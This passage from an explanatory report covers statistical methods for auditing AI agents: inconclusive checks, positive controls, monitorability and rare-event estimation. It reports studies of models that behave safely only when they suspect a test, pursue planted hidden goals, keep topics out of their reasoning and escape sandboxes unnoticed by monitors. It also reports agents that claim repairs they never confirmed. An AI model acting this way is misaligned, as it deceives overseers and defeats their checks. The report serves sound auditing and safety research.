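These *worst-case bounds* assume nothing about the inconclusive items. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) shows that the version in common use is a special case of bounds that Horowitz and Manski derived in 2000 for experiments with missing outcomes. The bounds can be wide, but *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) points out that they can still settle a comparison. If another agent's supported share were between 40 and 60 percent, the company's agent would have the higher share in this sample however the inconclusive runs were resolved.

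Sampling error widens the range further. With a one-sided 95 percent bound at each end, the range runs from about 71 to 97 percent. More checks of the same kind would narrow it toward 75 to 95 percent, but no further.

Dropping the 80 runs without a verdict and reporting 300 out of 320, or 94 percent, assumes that the missing verdicts are *missing completely at random*, meaning that whether a check reaches a verdict has nothing to do with the run. Under the weaker assumption of *missing at random*, as *Causal Quantile Treatment Effects with missing data by double-sampling* (2023) explains, the chance of observing an outcome may depend on other variables, but only on fully observed ones. An auditor could then calculate the supported share separately for short and long runs, for example, and weight the results. Both assumptions fail if the agent's reason affects whether the check reaches a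 verdict. For example, an agent that stops because it never found the database may leave few traces, while one that opens the permission file leaves an obvious one.

The company can also state a limited assumption. The experts found a contradiction in 6.25 percent of the runs with a verdict. If the company can defend the assumption that inconclusive runs are at most four times as likely as runs with a verdict to have a different reason, then at most 20 of the 80 inconclusive runs do, and the lower end of the range rises from 75 to 90 percent. This increase depends entirely on the factor of four.

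A better solution is to re-examine some of the inconclusive runs with a more expensive method. Frangakis and Rubin called this *double sampling* in 2001. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) applies it to health records, where researchers can telephone some of the patients with missing outcomes or have someone read their charts. The company could rerun an item ten times with the permission rule and ten times without it. Suppose the experts do this for 40 of the 80 runs, chosen at random, and find 24 supported, 12 contradicted and 4 still inconclusive. Each of the 40 represents two runs, so the supported share is now between (300 + 48)/400 and (300 + 56)/400, or 87 and 89 percent. With sampling error, the range is about 84 to 92 percent, which excludes the 94 percent that came from dropping the inconclusive runs. The choice must be random because if the experts picked the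 runs that looked easiest to resolve, they would still have to guess about the others.

### How often is the process check wrong?

A check can also reach the wrong verdict. The company can't measure how often this happens on its ordinary runs, because nobody knows why the agent really behaved as it did in them. It needs *positive controls*, which are systems with a known, planted behavior. For example, its engineers could train a copy of the agent to respect permissions only when it detects signs of a test, and mix that copy's safe runs in with the others. If the experts conclude that one of these runs was safe because of the permission rule, they are wrong.

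Let a be the share of runs with the intended reason in which the check supports that reason, and b the share of runs with a different reason in which the check still supports the intended one. Given a and b, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers q, the true share of safe runs with the intended reason. Suppose the check supports the intended reason in 87 percent of safe runs and a is 1. The true share is then 86 percent if b is 10 percent, but only 35 percent if b is 80 percent. A check that relied on the agent's own explanation might have a b that high, since an agent that holds back for another reason can still cite the rule.

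The zero-failure formula also applies to controls. If the experts correctly reject the permission explanation in all 59 control runs, the upper bound on b is 5 percent. But if the 59 runs come from a single altered agent, they belong to one cluster, and the bound covers only that planted behavior. To measure a, the company also needs runs in which it knows the permission rule was the reason.

A check's miss rate affects how many items an audit needs. When Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts would rule out a fault rate above 5 percent, they assumed that people recognize 80 percent of faults and automated scanners 50 percent. With a sensitivity of s, the rule of three becomes

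n ≈ 3/(s × limit)

which gives 75 transcripts for people and 120 for scanners, the same as their figures. Positive controls could replace these assumed sensitivities with measured ones.

Planted behavior may be easier or harder to detect than natural behavior. Mohl and colleagues found few clear faults in ordinary transcripts, so they altered tasks and prompts to create some. They used the resulting transcripts to develop their scanners but prudently excluded them from the final test, because a scanner that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones.

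Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined a model trained with a planted goal, which was to cater to known biases of reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. One bias favored chocolate in recipes, and when asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". The researchers traced this answer with an *attribution graph*, a partial map of the internal steps from a prompt to an output. Its nodes are *features*, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. The path from the features for reward-model biases to the answer was weak, and most of the influence came from features for recipes in general. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

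An auditor with only the graph might call the claim that the model recommended chocolate because of its hidden goal contradicted, while one with the suppression experiment would probably call it supported. Controls can therefore reveal an unclear standard for the verdict as well as errors in applying it. This control was also unusually easy to detect, because the bias features were active in every dialogue with the model, whatever the subject. A goal that nobody planted might be much harder to detect. Auditors should not trust a check that fails on controls like this one, but passing them is only limited evidence that the check would detect an unplanted goal.

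Srivastava applies the same idea to human reviewers. An audit should rely on their oversight only after they have caught planted errors at a realistic workload.

### When an item must pass several checks

The intended account often has several parts. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three language models as customer service agents for a shop and an airline, and accepted a successful run only if it passed six checks. The agent had to respect the user's stated wishes, answer direct questions, follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, report data accurately, and have actually done what it claimed. If each check I_j is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the result for a run is

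success × I₁ × I₂ × … × I₆

so one failure disqualifies the run. Between 27 and 78 percent of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes failed at least one check. GPT-5 completed 58 percent of the retail tasks and 44 percent of the airline tasks in all four attempts. When every attempt also had to pass the checks, no model exceeded 24 percent.

These were successful tasks rather than safe outcomes, and some of the violations would matter little for safety. GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own. If each of the six checks wrongly fails 3 percent of sound runs, together they disqualify up to 18 percent of them.

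The result also depends heavily on which rules the audit includes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined agent runs with perfect benchmark scores. In 128 of 140 runs by a Claude model, the agent broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Huang found violations of the same rule in 452 of the 456 telecom runs and reported them separately from violations of other rules. If the rule had been a required check, almost no run would have passed, and readers would have learned nothing about safety.

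The experts should run every check on the same items if they can, and simply count the items that pass all of them. This automatically accounts for any relationship between the checks. If the checks come from separate samples, the auditors know only the failure rate p_j for each requirement, and the share of items that fail at least one is between

max p_j and min(1, Σ p_j)

If four checks have failure rates of 2, 3, 4 and 6 percent, between 6 and 15 percent of items fail at least one check. These bounds hold whether or not the failures are independent. If they were independent, the figure would be 14.2 percent.

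Upper bounds from samples add up in the same way, as Huang proves, but so do their chances of error. Suppose the company runs four checks, each on a different random sample of 400 runs, and finds no failures. To keep the total chance of error at 5 percent, each bound can have only a 1.25 percent chance of error. Each upper bound is 1.1 percent, and their sum is 4.4 percent. Running all four checks on one sample of 400 and finding no failures would give the usual bound of 0.75 percent, from a quarter as many transcripts.

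Auditors may also use two checks as backups for each other, so that an unsafe process escapes only if both miss it. If one check misses 10 percent of cases and the other 20 percent, independence would imply that both miss 2 percent. But Srivastava uses bounds by Fréchet,

max(0, p_a + p_b − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p_a, p_b)

which here allow anything from 0 to 10 percent. In the worst case the second check adds nothing. Srivastava therefore treats two safeguards as possibly correlated unless a test with both of them weakened shows otherwise.

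Huang's data include a clear case of such dependence. An automated monitor, trained to predict which runs the benchmark would score as failures, flagged 161 of the 231 failed runs. If its flags were independent of the benchmark's verdicts, the expected number would be 93. This agreement does not confirm the verdicts, because the monitor was trained on them. The monitor flagged none of the 30 cases in which phone lines were restored after the contract had ended, a violation that the benchmark did not penalize.

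### How often do current methods reach a verdict?

Attribution graphs come closest to a direct check of how a model produced a response, but they often fail. Lindsey and colleagues reported "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried" on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose these prompts themselves, so the figure does not estimate how often the method would work on a random sample of real use. They also call the successful examples in their paper a biased sample.

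An audit of 400 safe items with the same 25 percent success rate would produce 100 verdicts. Even if 95 of these supported the intended reason, the supported share of all 400 items could be anywhere from 24 to 99 percent, because the other 300 would have no verdict.

After some failed checks, we also can't tell whether the mechanism is absent or undetected. Lindsey and colleagues examined rhyming poems by Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of them. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or their tool may have missed the features. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

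Even a clear graph is a hypothesis, because it describes a simplified replacement for the model. The researchers test it by intervening in the original model. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared in the graph to identify Texas first and then its capital. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Reading a graph usually took a trained person one to two hours when the method worked, and such experiments could take longer. At that rate, reading the graphs for 400 items would take at least 400 hours.

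*ADAG* (2026) automates part of this work by having a language model summarize what groups of neurons do. It applies the method to selected tasks, such as questions about state capitals and prompts that elicit harmful medical advice. These results can show that an automatic description is useful, but an auditor would need to run the method on a random sample of transcripts to learn how often it produces a verdict.

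### Visible reasoning as evidence

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is available for far more items. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and this reasoning. From AISI's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

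One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra worked without written steps and solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, connect both abilities to how OpenAI's models develop. Better prediction of text improves reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning can improve control over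 what the model writes. They call these abilities imperfect measures of how well a model can be monitored through its reasoning, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

Written reasoning is therefore stronger evidence against an account than for it. If the company's agent writes that it is leaving the database alone because this looks like a test, the experts have good evidence against the permission account. If it writes nothing like that, they learn little. Suppose that in 120 of the 300 supported runs, the only support was the agent's reasoning. If the experts reclassify those runs as inconclusive, the supported share is between 45 and 95 percent, rather than between 75 and 95 percent.

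An audit that checks only actions can also miss failures. The institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions. An auditor who can also inspect the files afterwards and rerun the task may catch more, but measuring how much more would require a test with positive controls.

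### What the transcripts establish, rule by rule

Huang's framework keeps the evidence for each rule separate instead of reducing it to a single percentage. Auditors state the rule, the system it applies to, when a run gives the system an opportunity to break it, and what evidence would be enough. That evidence can be a guarantee for every run, a test set in which the opportunity arose and the system never broke the rule, or an upper bound on the violation rate in a named population. An *assurance ledger* then lists each rule as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed.

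Huang tried this on the 456 telecom runs, using 20 rules from the company policy in the benchmark. The benchmark scored 231 runs as failures and 225 as successes. Of the successes, 160 broke at least one rule other than the formatting rule. Another 10 included an unsupported action, such as telling the customer that the fault was fixed when no diagnostic had confirmed it. The other 55 successes (24 percent) had no recorded fault of either kind. The trained monitor flagged six of these, and Huang does not treat the remaining 49 as compliant, because each method can find only the failures it was built to detect.

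The 24 percent does not estimate how often successful agents behave properly in general, because four of the rules depended on information about the fault that the agent never saw, and many were procedural, such as checking the status bar before trying a repair.

One of the more serious rules forbids restoring a phone line after the records show that its contract has ended. This situation arose in 32 of the 456 runs, and the agent broke the rule in 30 of them. That is 94 percent of the runs where the rule applied, but only 7 percent of all runs. An audit that divided by all 456 runs would make the agent look fairly reliable on a rule that it almost always broke when it applied. The company should likewise report separately the safe runs in which its agent had no opportunity to overstep.

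The benchmark counted 22 of those 30 runs as successes. Huang proves that a bound on the rate of bad outcomes does not by itself limit the rate of such violations. If u is an upper bound on the rate of bad outcomes and b is an upper bound on the share of runs that break a rule but end well, the violation rate is at most u + b. Without evidence about b, the violation rate could be anything up to 100 percent, and measuring outcomes better does not lower that limit.

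The ledger lists the contract rule as addressed but not established for the agent as tested. Huang also replayed the runs through a *gate*, a program that checks each tool call and refuses forbidden ones. The gate rejected all 30 restorations. This establishes the rule only for a system with the gate, and only if every call passes through it. A stricter rule, against restoring a line whose contract has actually ended, remains unaddressed for both systems because the logs contain only what the records showed. The ledger lists the seven rules that had no violations as established only for the 456 runs.

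A rule checker can also miss a bad decision that breaks no rule. In one run, the agent checked a customer's data allowance twice, told them plenty was left, and then sold them an extra gigabyte for two dollars. It had followed the rules on checking usage, quoting a price and limiting the amount. The check for supported actions caught the sale because only an exhausted allowance would have justified it.

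An auditor cannot verify from a single run that the agent held back because it lacked permission. Huang classifies this as a property of pairs of runs, so testing it requires a rerun with the permission changed.

### One cause behind many items

An average over items can hide a cause that they all share. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Suppose the company's agent respects permissions only when it has read the rule and also suspects a test. In each of 400 safe runs, the experts may correctly find that the agent read the rule and stopped because of it. The supported share would be high, yet all 400 runs could turn out differently if the agent did not suspect a test. The runs form a single cluster with respect to that suspicion, so reading more of them would not help.

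The company can respond by making separate claims for runs with and without the suspected cause. Suppose 360 of the 400 runs took place on a test server and 40 on a live one, and the checks support the intended reason in 350 of the test runs and 20 of the live ones. The overall share is 92.5 percent, but the share on the live server is only 50 percent, with an interval from 34 to 66 percent. This comparison requires enough runs of each kind, and the company must choose the groups before it knows the results. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as task difficulty.

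If the cause is present in nearly every run, the company needs an experiment. The experts could take 100 safe items at random and rerun each one twice, once unchanged and once with the signs of a test removed. The unchanged rerun is needed because some reruns would be unsafe by chance even if nothing were changed. Suppose 2 of the unchanged reruns and 14 of the altered ones are unsafe, with no item unsafe both times. Removing the signs then raised the unsafe rate by 12 percentage points, with an interval from about 5 to 19.

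Such an experiment tests only a cause someone has thought of, and the alteration may introduce new signs of a test. For severe or irreversible harms, Srivastava therefore also requires at least one written scenario in which a shared component fails everywhere at once. The company doesn't have to estimate the scenario's probability, but it must show that it could withstand the loss. Until someone has assessed whether it could, the claim remains unresolved, even if the average looks good.

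## How can behaviour too rare to appear in the sample be estimated?

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs will usually be missing from the company's 400 transcripts, but if customers start a million runs a month, it will happen about 100 times each month. To estimate its rate, auditors have to measure something more common, and the right choice depends on why the failure is rare.

The agent might fail in one run in 10,000 overall because every task has an elicitation probability, q, of 0.0001, or because one task in 1,000 has a q of 0.1 and the rest have a q of zero. In the first case, the experts will find the failure if they run any task often enough. In the second, a random set of 400 tasks has a 67 percent chance of containing no task that can elicit the failure, and rerunning those tasks will then never reveal it.

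In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the problem of estimating how likely a language model is to produce an output that random sampling would almost never find, given an exactly specified distribution of inputs. In their experiments the model always gave its most probable output, so an output was rare only because the prompts that led to it were rare. Several papers from 2026 instead study rare responses, for which the statistics are simpler.

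### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Let A(x) be the probability that the audited model gives response x to a certain prompt, and let h(x) be 1 if x is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The elicitation probability is the total probability of all unsafe responses:

q = Σ A(x) × h(x)

Now take a second model, called the *proposal*, which gives response x with probability B(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by B(x) changes nothing:

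q = Σ B(x) × [A(x)/B(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is the average of h(x) × A(x)/B(x) over responses from the proposal. Auditors can therefore draw n responses from a proposal that misbehaves often and estimate q by

(1/n) × Σ h(x_i) × A(x_i)/B(x_i)

This is *importance sampling*, and A/B is the weight of a response. The weights work like those for oversampled transcripts, except that the auditors generate new responses instead of choosing among existing ones. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every unsafe response that the audited model can.

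Suppose that q is 0.0001 and that the proposal gives an unsafe response 20 percent of the time. Of 500 responses from the proposal, about 100 will be unsafe. If they all have the same weight, that weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which equals q. Only the count of unsafe responses is uncertain, so the relative standard error is √[0.8/(0.2 × 500)], or about 9 percent. By contrast, 500 responses from the audited model itself would include no unsafe responses 95 percent of the time. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million responses to reach the same precision.

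In practice the weights differ. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into a part that comes from too few unsafe responses and a part that comes from unequal weights. If r is the proposal's unsafe rate and c is the standard deviation of the weights among unsafe responses divided by their mean, the relative standard error is

√{[(1 − r)/r + c²/r] / n}

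In the example, it rises from 9 percent to 13 percent if c is 1, to 31 percent if c is 3, and to 100 percent if c is 10.

Large values of c are hard to avoid with language models. A model generates its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weight is the product of the ratios for all the tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5 percent at every token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 130 over 100 tokens and 17,000 over 200, and an agent's transcript can be many times longer than that.

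The ideal proposal would give only unsafe responses, in the same proportions as the audited model gives them. Every weight would then equal q, so a single response would be enough. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing q, but it shows that a good proposal has to give the same kinds of unsafe responses as the audited model, as well as giving them more often.

### One answer or 10,000

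Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to harmful responses. They first sampled directly to find out how much ordinary tests miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without the tricks that attackers use. For each request, they collected one "greedy" response, in which the model picks the most probable token at each step, and 10,000 random ones. A judge decided which were harmful. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

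| Model | Greedy response | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of attempts per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B after a few attempts at each, but to more requests after 1,000 attempts at each.

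With so many attempts, even a very accurate judge could produce high figures by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would have a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. For Olmo, however, false alarms can account for at most 17.9 percent of the requests. Unless the judge makes more mistakes on the other models' responses, most of the increase for the two Llama models and Qwen is therefore real.

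Angell and colleagues then built a proposal for each model by altering a copy of it. They compared many proposals on a tenth of the requests and chose the one closest to the ideal. To keep the weights from varying too much, a proposal could blend the altered copy's token probabilities with the original model's, or switch back to the original model partway through a response, after which every ratio is 1. With 500 to 1,000 responses per request, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 responses sampled directly from the original model. The method also worked for estimating flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless but leading questions, and it helped most where these were rare.

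The saving is far below the 2,500-fold saving in the example with equal weights. Unequal weights are one likely reason. Another is that many requests had a much higher q, which leaves less to gain. The reference estimates are also imprecise for the rarest responses. At a q of 0.01 percent, 10,000 direct responses contain one harmful response on average, and the exact 95 percent interval after one case runs from 0.0003 to 0.056 percent. Angell and colleagues report that they can estimate probabilities of this size from 500 responses, but the comparison can confirm those estimates only to within about an order of magnitude. They also left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful responses.

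An estimate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million for the original and 19 percent for the worst rewording. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed the pattern. In 100 attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11 percent of the original requests and to 61 percent of the worst rewordings.

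Such differences between wordings raise the problem of rare prompts again. If one wording in 25 has a q of 19 percent and the others are near zero, the average over wordings is about 0.8 percent, and almost all of it comes from that one wording. An auditor who measured only one of the other 24, however precisely, would miss the wording that matters.

### Copying promising partial responses

*Splitting* methods don't need a second model. They divide a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the rare event's probability as a product of conditional ones:

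P(final level) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(final level | level before it)

Suppose the company's agent wipes backups only after passing through three earlier stages, such as searching for more disk space, and one run in ten goes on at each of the four steps from the start to the wipe. The probability that a run wipes backups is then 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. The auditors start 1,000 runs and keep the roughly 100 that reach the first stage. They copy these until they have 1,000 again and let each copy continue at random. If they do this at every stage and the four estimates are independent, the relative standard error of the estimated probability is √[4 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)], or about 19 percent. With 4,000 complete runs and no copying, it would be about 158 percent.

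The independence assumption is optimistic because copies of the same original share a beginning. If the 1,000 copies come from 100 originals, they form 100 clusters, and an oddity in one original appears in all of its copies. The method works in stages, so it also fails if the dangerous runs show no early sign, as when an agent wipes backups without warning at the last step.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that always keeps some ordinary responses. Each of N partial responses starts with a weight of 1/N. At set points, the method groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in the rare behavior and gives every group about the same number of places. It fills each group's places by drawing from that group at random, in proportion to weight, then divides the group's total weight equally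 among the copies.

For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 partial responses look promising and 980 look ordinary. After the redistribution, each group has 500. Each promising response has a weight of 0.02/500 = 0.00004, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.98/500 = 0.00196. If five promising responses and no ordinary ones turn out unsafe, the estimate is 5 × 0.00004 = 0.0002.

This is unbiased because a partial response with weight w, in a group with total weight W and n places, receives n × w/W copies on average, each with weight W/n, so its expected total weight is still w. Bad guesses about which responses are promising make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as with a poor judge in stratified sampling.

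In the experiments, a bad guess could make the method less efficient than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small model would continue a children's story with toxic text, which happened about once in 80,000 attempts. Compared with direct sampling, their method needed about 2.6 times as many samples when they grouped partial stories by how toxic they already were, and about half as many when they grouped them first by the model's internal activity and only later by toxicity. The method of Angell and colleagues would have needed about 1.6 times as many samples as direct sampling on this prompt, judging by the spread of its estimates over 40 repetitions. Even the best version had a spread larger than the probability itself, so a single estimate would have been a rough guide at best.

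### Which methods can an auditor use?

The auditor's choice of method often depends on access to the model. Importance sampling requires the probability that the audited model would give each response. Angell and colleagues also need the model's internal parameters to build the proposal. Yang and colleagues train the proposal, so they need gradients too, which show how a small change to the parameters would affect the output.

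With that access, Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They tested more than 300, such as the appearance of a particular word in a short text, and some were as rare as one in a billion. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included in the comparison. The estimates were still rough. On the small model GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average.

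They chose these events because they could check the answers. At every step of an ordinary run, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including those it doesn't pick. Adding up the target token's probabilities at each step until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the share of runs in which it appears, and even runs without the token contribute to the estimate. An auditor could use this method for a behavior that always begins with one recognizable token, such as a particular command. Few unsafe behaviors are that simple. For example, an agent can usually delete a file in several ways.

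*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less access to the model. It cuts a finished response at some point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favors extreme scores. It then corrects its estimates for that bias. The paper tests the method on a small story-writing model, using scores such as how hard the text is to read. The method needs a graded score rather than a verdict of safe or unsafe. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

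For rare prompts, Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the model's internal activity rather than to text. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply it to the prompts themselves, using only the model's responses. They start with random prompts, then repeatedly keep those that produce the most extreme responses and vary them. They estimated how often ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers, in some cases from only 200 responses. Because the prompts come from an artificial distribution built with another model's help, Eshra and colleagues describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behavior.

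| Method | What is rare | Access needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Response | Weights | Harmful answers, flattery, invented facts |
| Yang and colleagues | Response | Weights and gradients | Particular words, profanity |
| Liu and colleagues | Response | Internal activity; restarting a response partway | Toxic stories, harmful answers |
| Dorman and colleagues | Response | Restarting a response partway | Hard-to-read or improbable stories |
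| Parulekar and Liu | Prompt | Internal activity | Single next tokens |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt | Responses only | Overlong and repetitive answers |

If the company built its agent on another developer's model, it probably has access only to the model's responses, so it would have to ask the developer to run most of these methods. None of the tests in the table involves an agent at work. Angell and colleagues expect their method to extend to models that reason at length and to longer conversations, but tested neither. The company could simplify the problem by starting each test from a stored moment just before a risky decision and estimating only the probability of the next action. That estimate would leave out the chance that the agent reaches a dangerous moment that no stored run contains.

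### Rare prompts

Importance sampling can also favor prompts that are likely to cause a failure. Auditors then weight each result by the prompt's probability in actual use divided by its chance of selection. They know the probability in actual use when they have defined the prompts by a formula, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* did with templates for math problems, but nobody has such a formula for the tasks customers will write.

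Wu and Hilton compared two approaches on small models. One searched for inputs that produced the rare output and reweighted them. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's scores for possible outputs, then extrapolated to the rare one. Both did better than direct sampling, and the search did best.

Parulekar and Liu report that for the very rarest outputs, the search often finds no input that produces the output and returns an estimate of zero. The extrapolation avoids zeros by dividing each recorded pattern of internal activity into two parts and recombining the parts as if they were independent, so that 1,000 patterns yield a million combinations. Since the parts are not independent, it tends to overestimate the probability. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their own splitting method usually beat this extrapolation. When they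 penalized underestimates much more heavily, as an auditor of catastrophic risks might, the extrapolation could do better because of its upward bias.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts in a sample of ordinary ones. A test of 1,000 prompts may produce no failure, but some of those prompts will have been more likely to cause one than others. The method measures how quickly the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour) grows as the number of prompts increases, then extends that trend to larger samples.

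Each prompt first receives a score

ψ = −ln(−ln q)

which rises with q and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, many distributions have a tail in which the logarithm of S falls roughly along a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n future prompts should be about as extreme as the top 1/n of all prompts, so they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

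ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, so the score rises with n. Converting back with q = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives the forecast.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the highest q is 0.0001 and the tenth highest is 0.000001, and that the fitted line passes through both. Then −ln q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, as the prompts become ten times as rare. Extending the line divides −ln q by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

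| Number of prompts | −ln q | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.22% |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73 | 6.5% |

A small error in the slope changes the forecast a lot. For 100,000 prompts, the forecast would be 0.9 percent if the factor were 1.4 instead of 1.5, and 2.7 percent if it were 1.6.

The forecast for the worst prompt is not the unsafe rate, which is an average over all prompts. Jones and colleagues also use the fitted tail to forecast the share of prompts with a q above some threshold, and the chance of at least one unsafe response to n prompts,

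1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_n)

This last figure can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. With 100,000 prompts that each have a q of one in 100,000, it is 63 percent.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among tens of thousands. Across all combinations of sample sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This share was 86 percent when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000.

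The other 28 percent must have included some very large errors, because the average error over all combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Even if every good forecast had been off by the full factor of ten, the rest would have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. These errors mostly concern tiny probabilities, since forecasts differed from the truth by less than two percentage points on average. They would still matter to an auditor who multiplies the probability by millions of attempts.

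The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. For a safety claim, it is better to overestimate than underestimate, but a forecast that is too low one time in three cannot serve as an upper bound. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates in future work.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any responses, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 responses to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those with a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's q would exceed 50 percent. Drawing 500 responses to each of 1,000 test prompts requires half a million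 responses, and most prompts will still show no failure.

Angell and colleagues reduce this cost by estimating each q with importance sampling, which also lets them count any response that the judge considers harmful. They then made a forecast of their own for 7,725 reworded requests, using 30 percent of them to predict the rest. If F is the share of test prompts with a q of at most some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is

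1 − Fⁿ

The predictions were close to the actual results, but the test was easier than a real forecast. Because the split was random, nearly every request had rewordings in both parts, so the method was not tested on new kinds of request. The formula also uses only the observed values of q and does not extrapolate the tail beyond them. If none of the roughly 2,300 test prompts exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. The zero-failure bound is more cautious, since it allows that up to 0.13 percent of prompts could exceed the threshold. At that rate, the chance of at least one among 1,000 new prompts is 73 percent.

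### When the estimate is wrong

Importance sampling fails most dangerously when the proposal rarely produces one form of the behaviour, because the estimate can be far too low while its reported error is small. Suppose the company's agent deletes unrelated files in 0.004 percent of runs of some task and switches off a security check in 0.006 percent, for a total of 0.01 percent. Files are deleted in 20 percent of runs from the proposal, but the check is switched off in only 0.001 percent. An audit of 500 runs from the proposal then has a 99.5 percent chance of including no case in which the check is switched off. In that event, the auditors will report a rate of about 0.004 percent with a relative error of 9 percent, when the true rate is two and a half times as high.

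The estimate is still unbiased, because it is far too high in the remaining 0.5 percent of audits. A single run with the security check switched off has a weight of 6 and adds 1.2 percentage points to the estimate.

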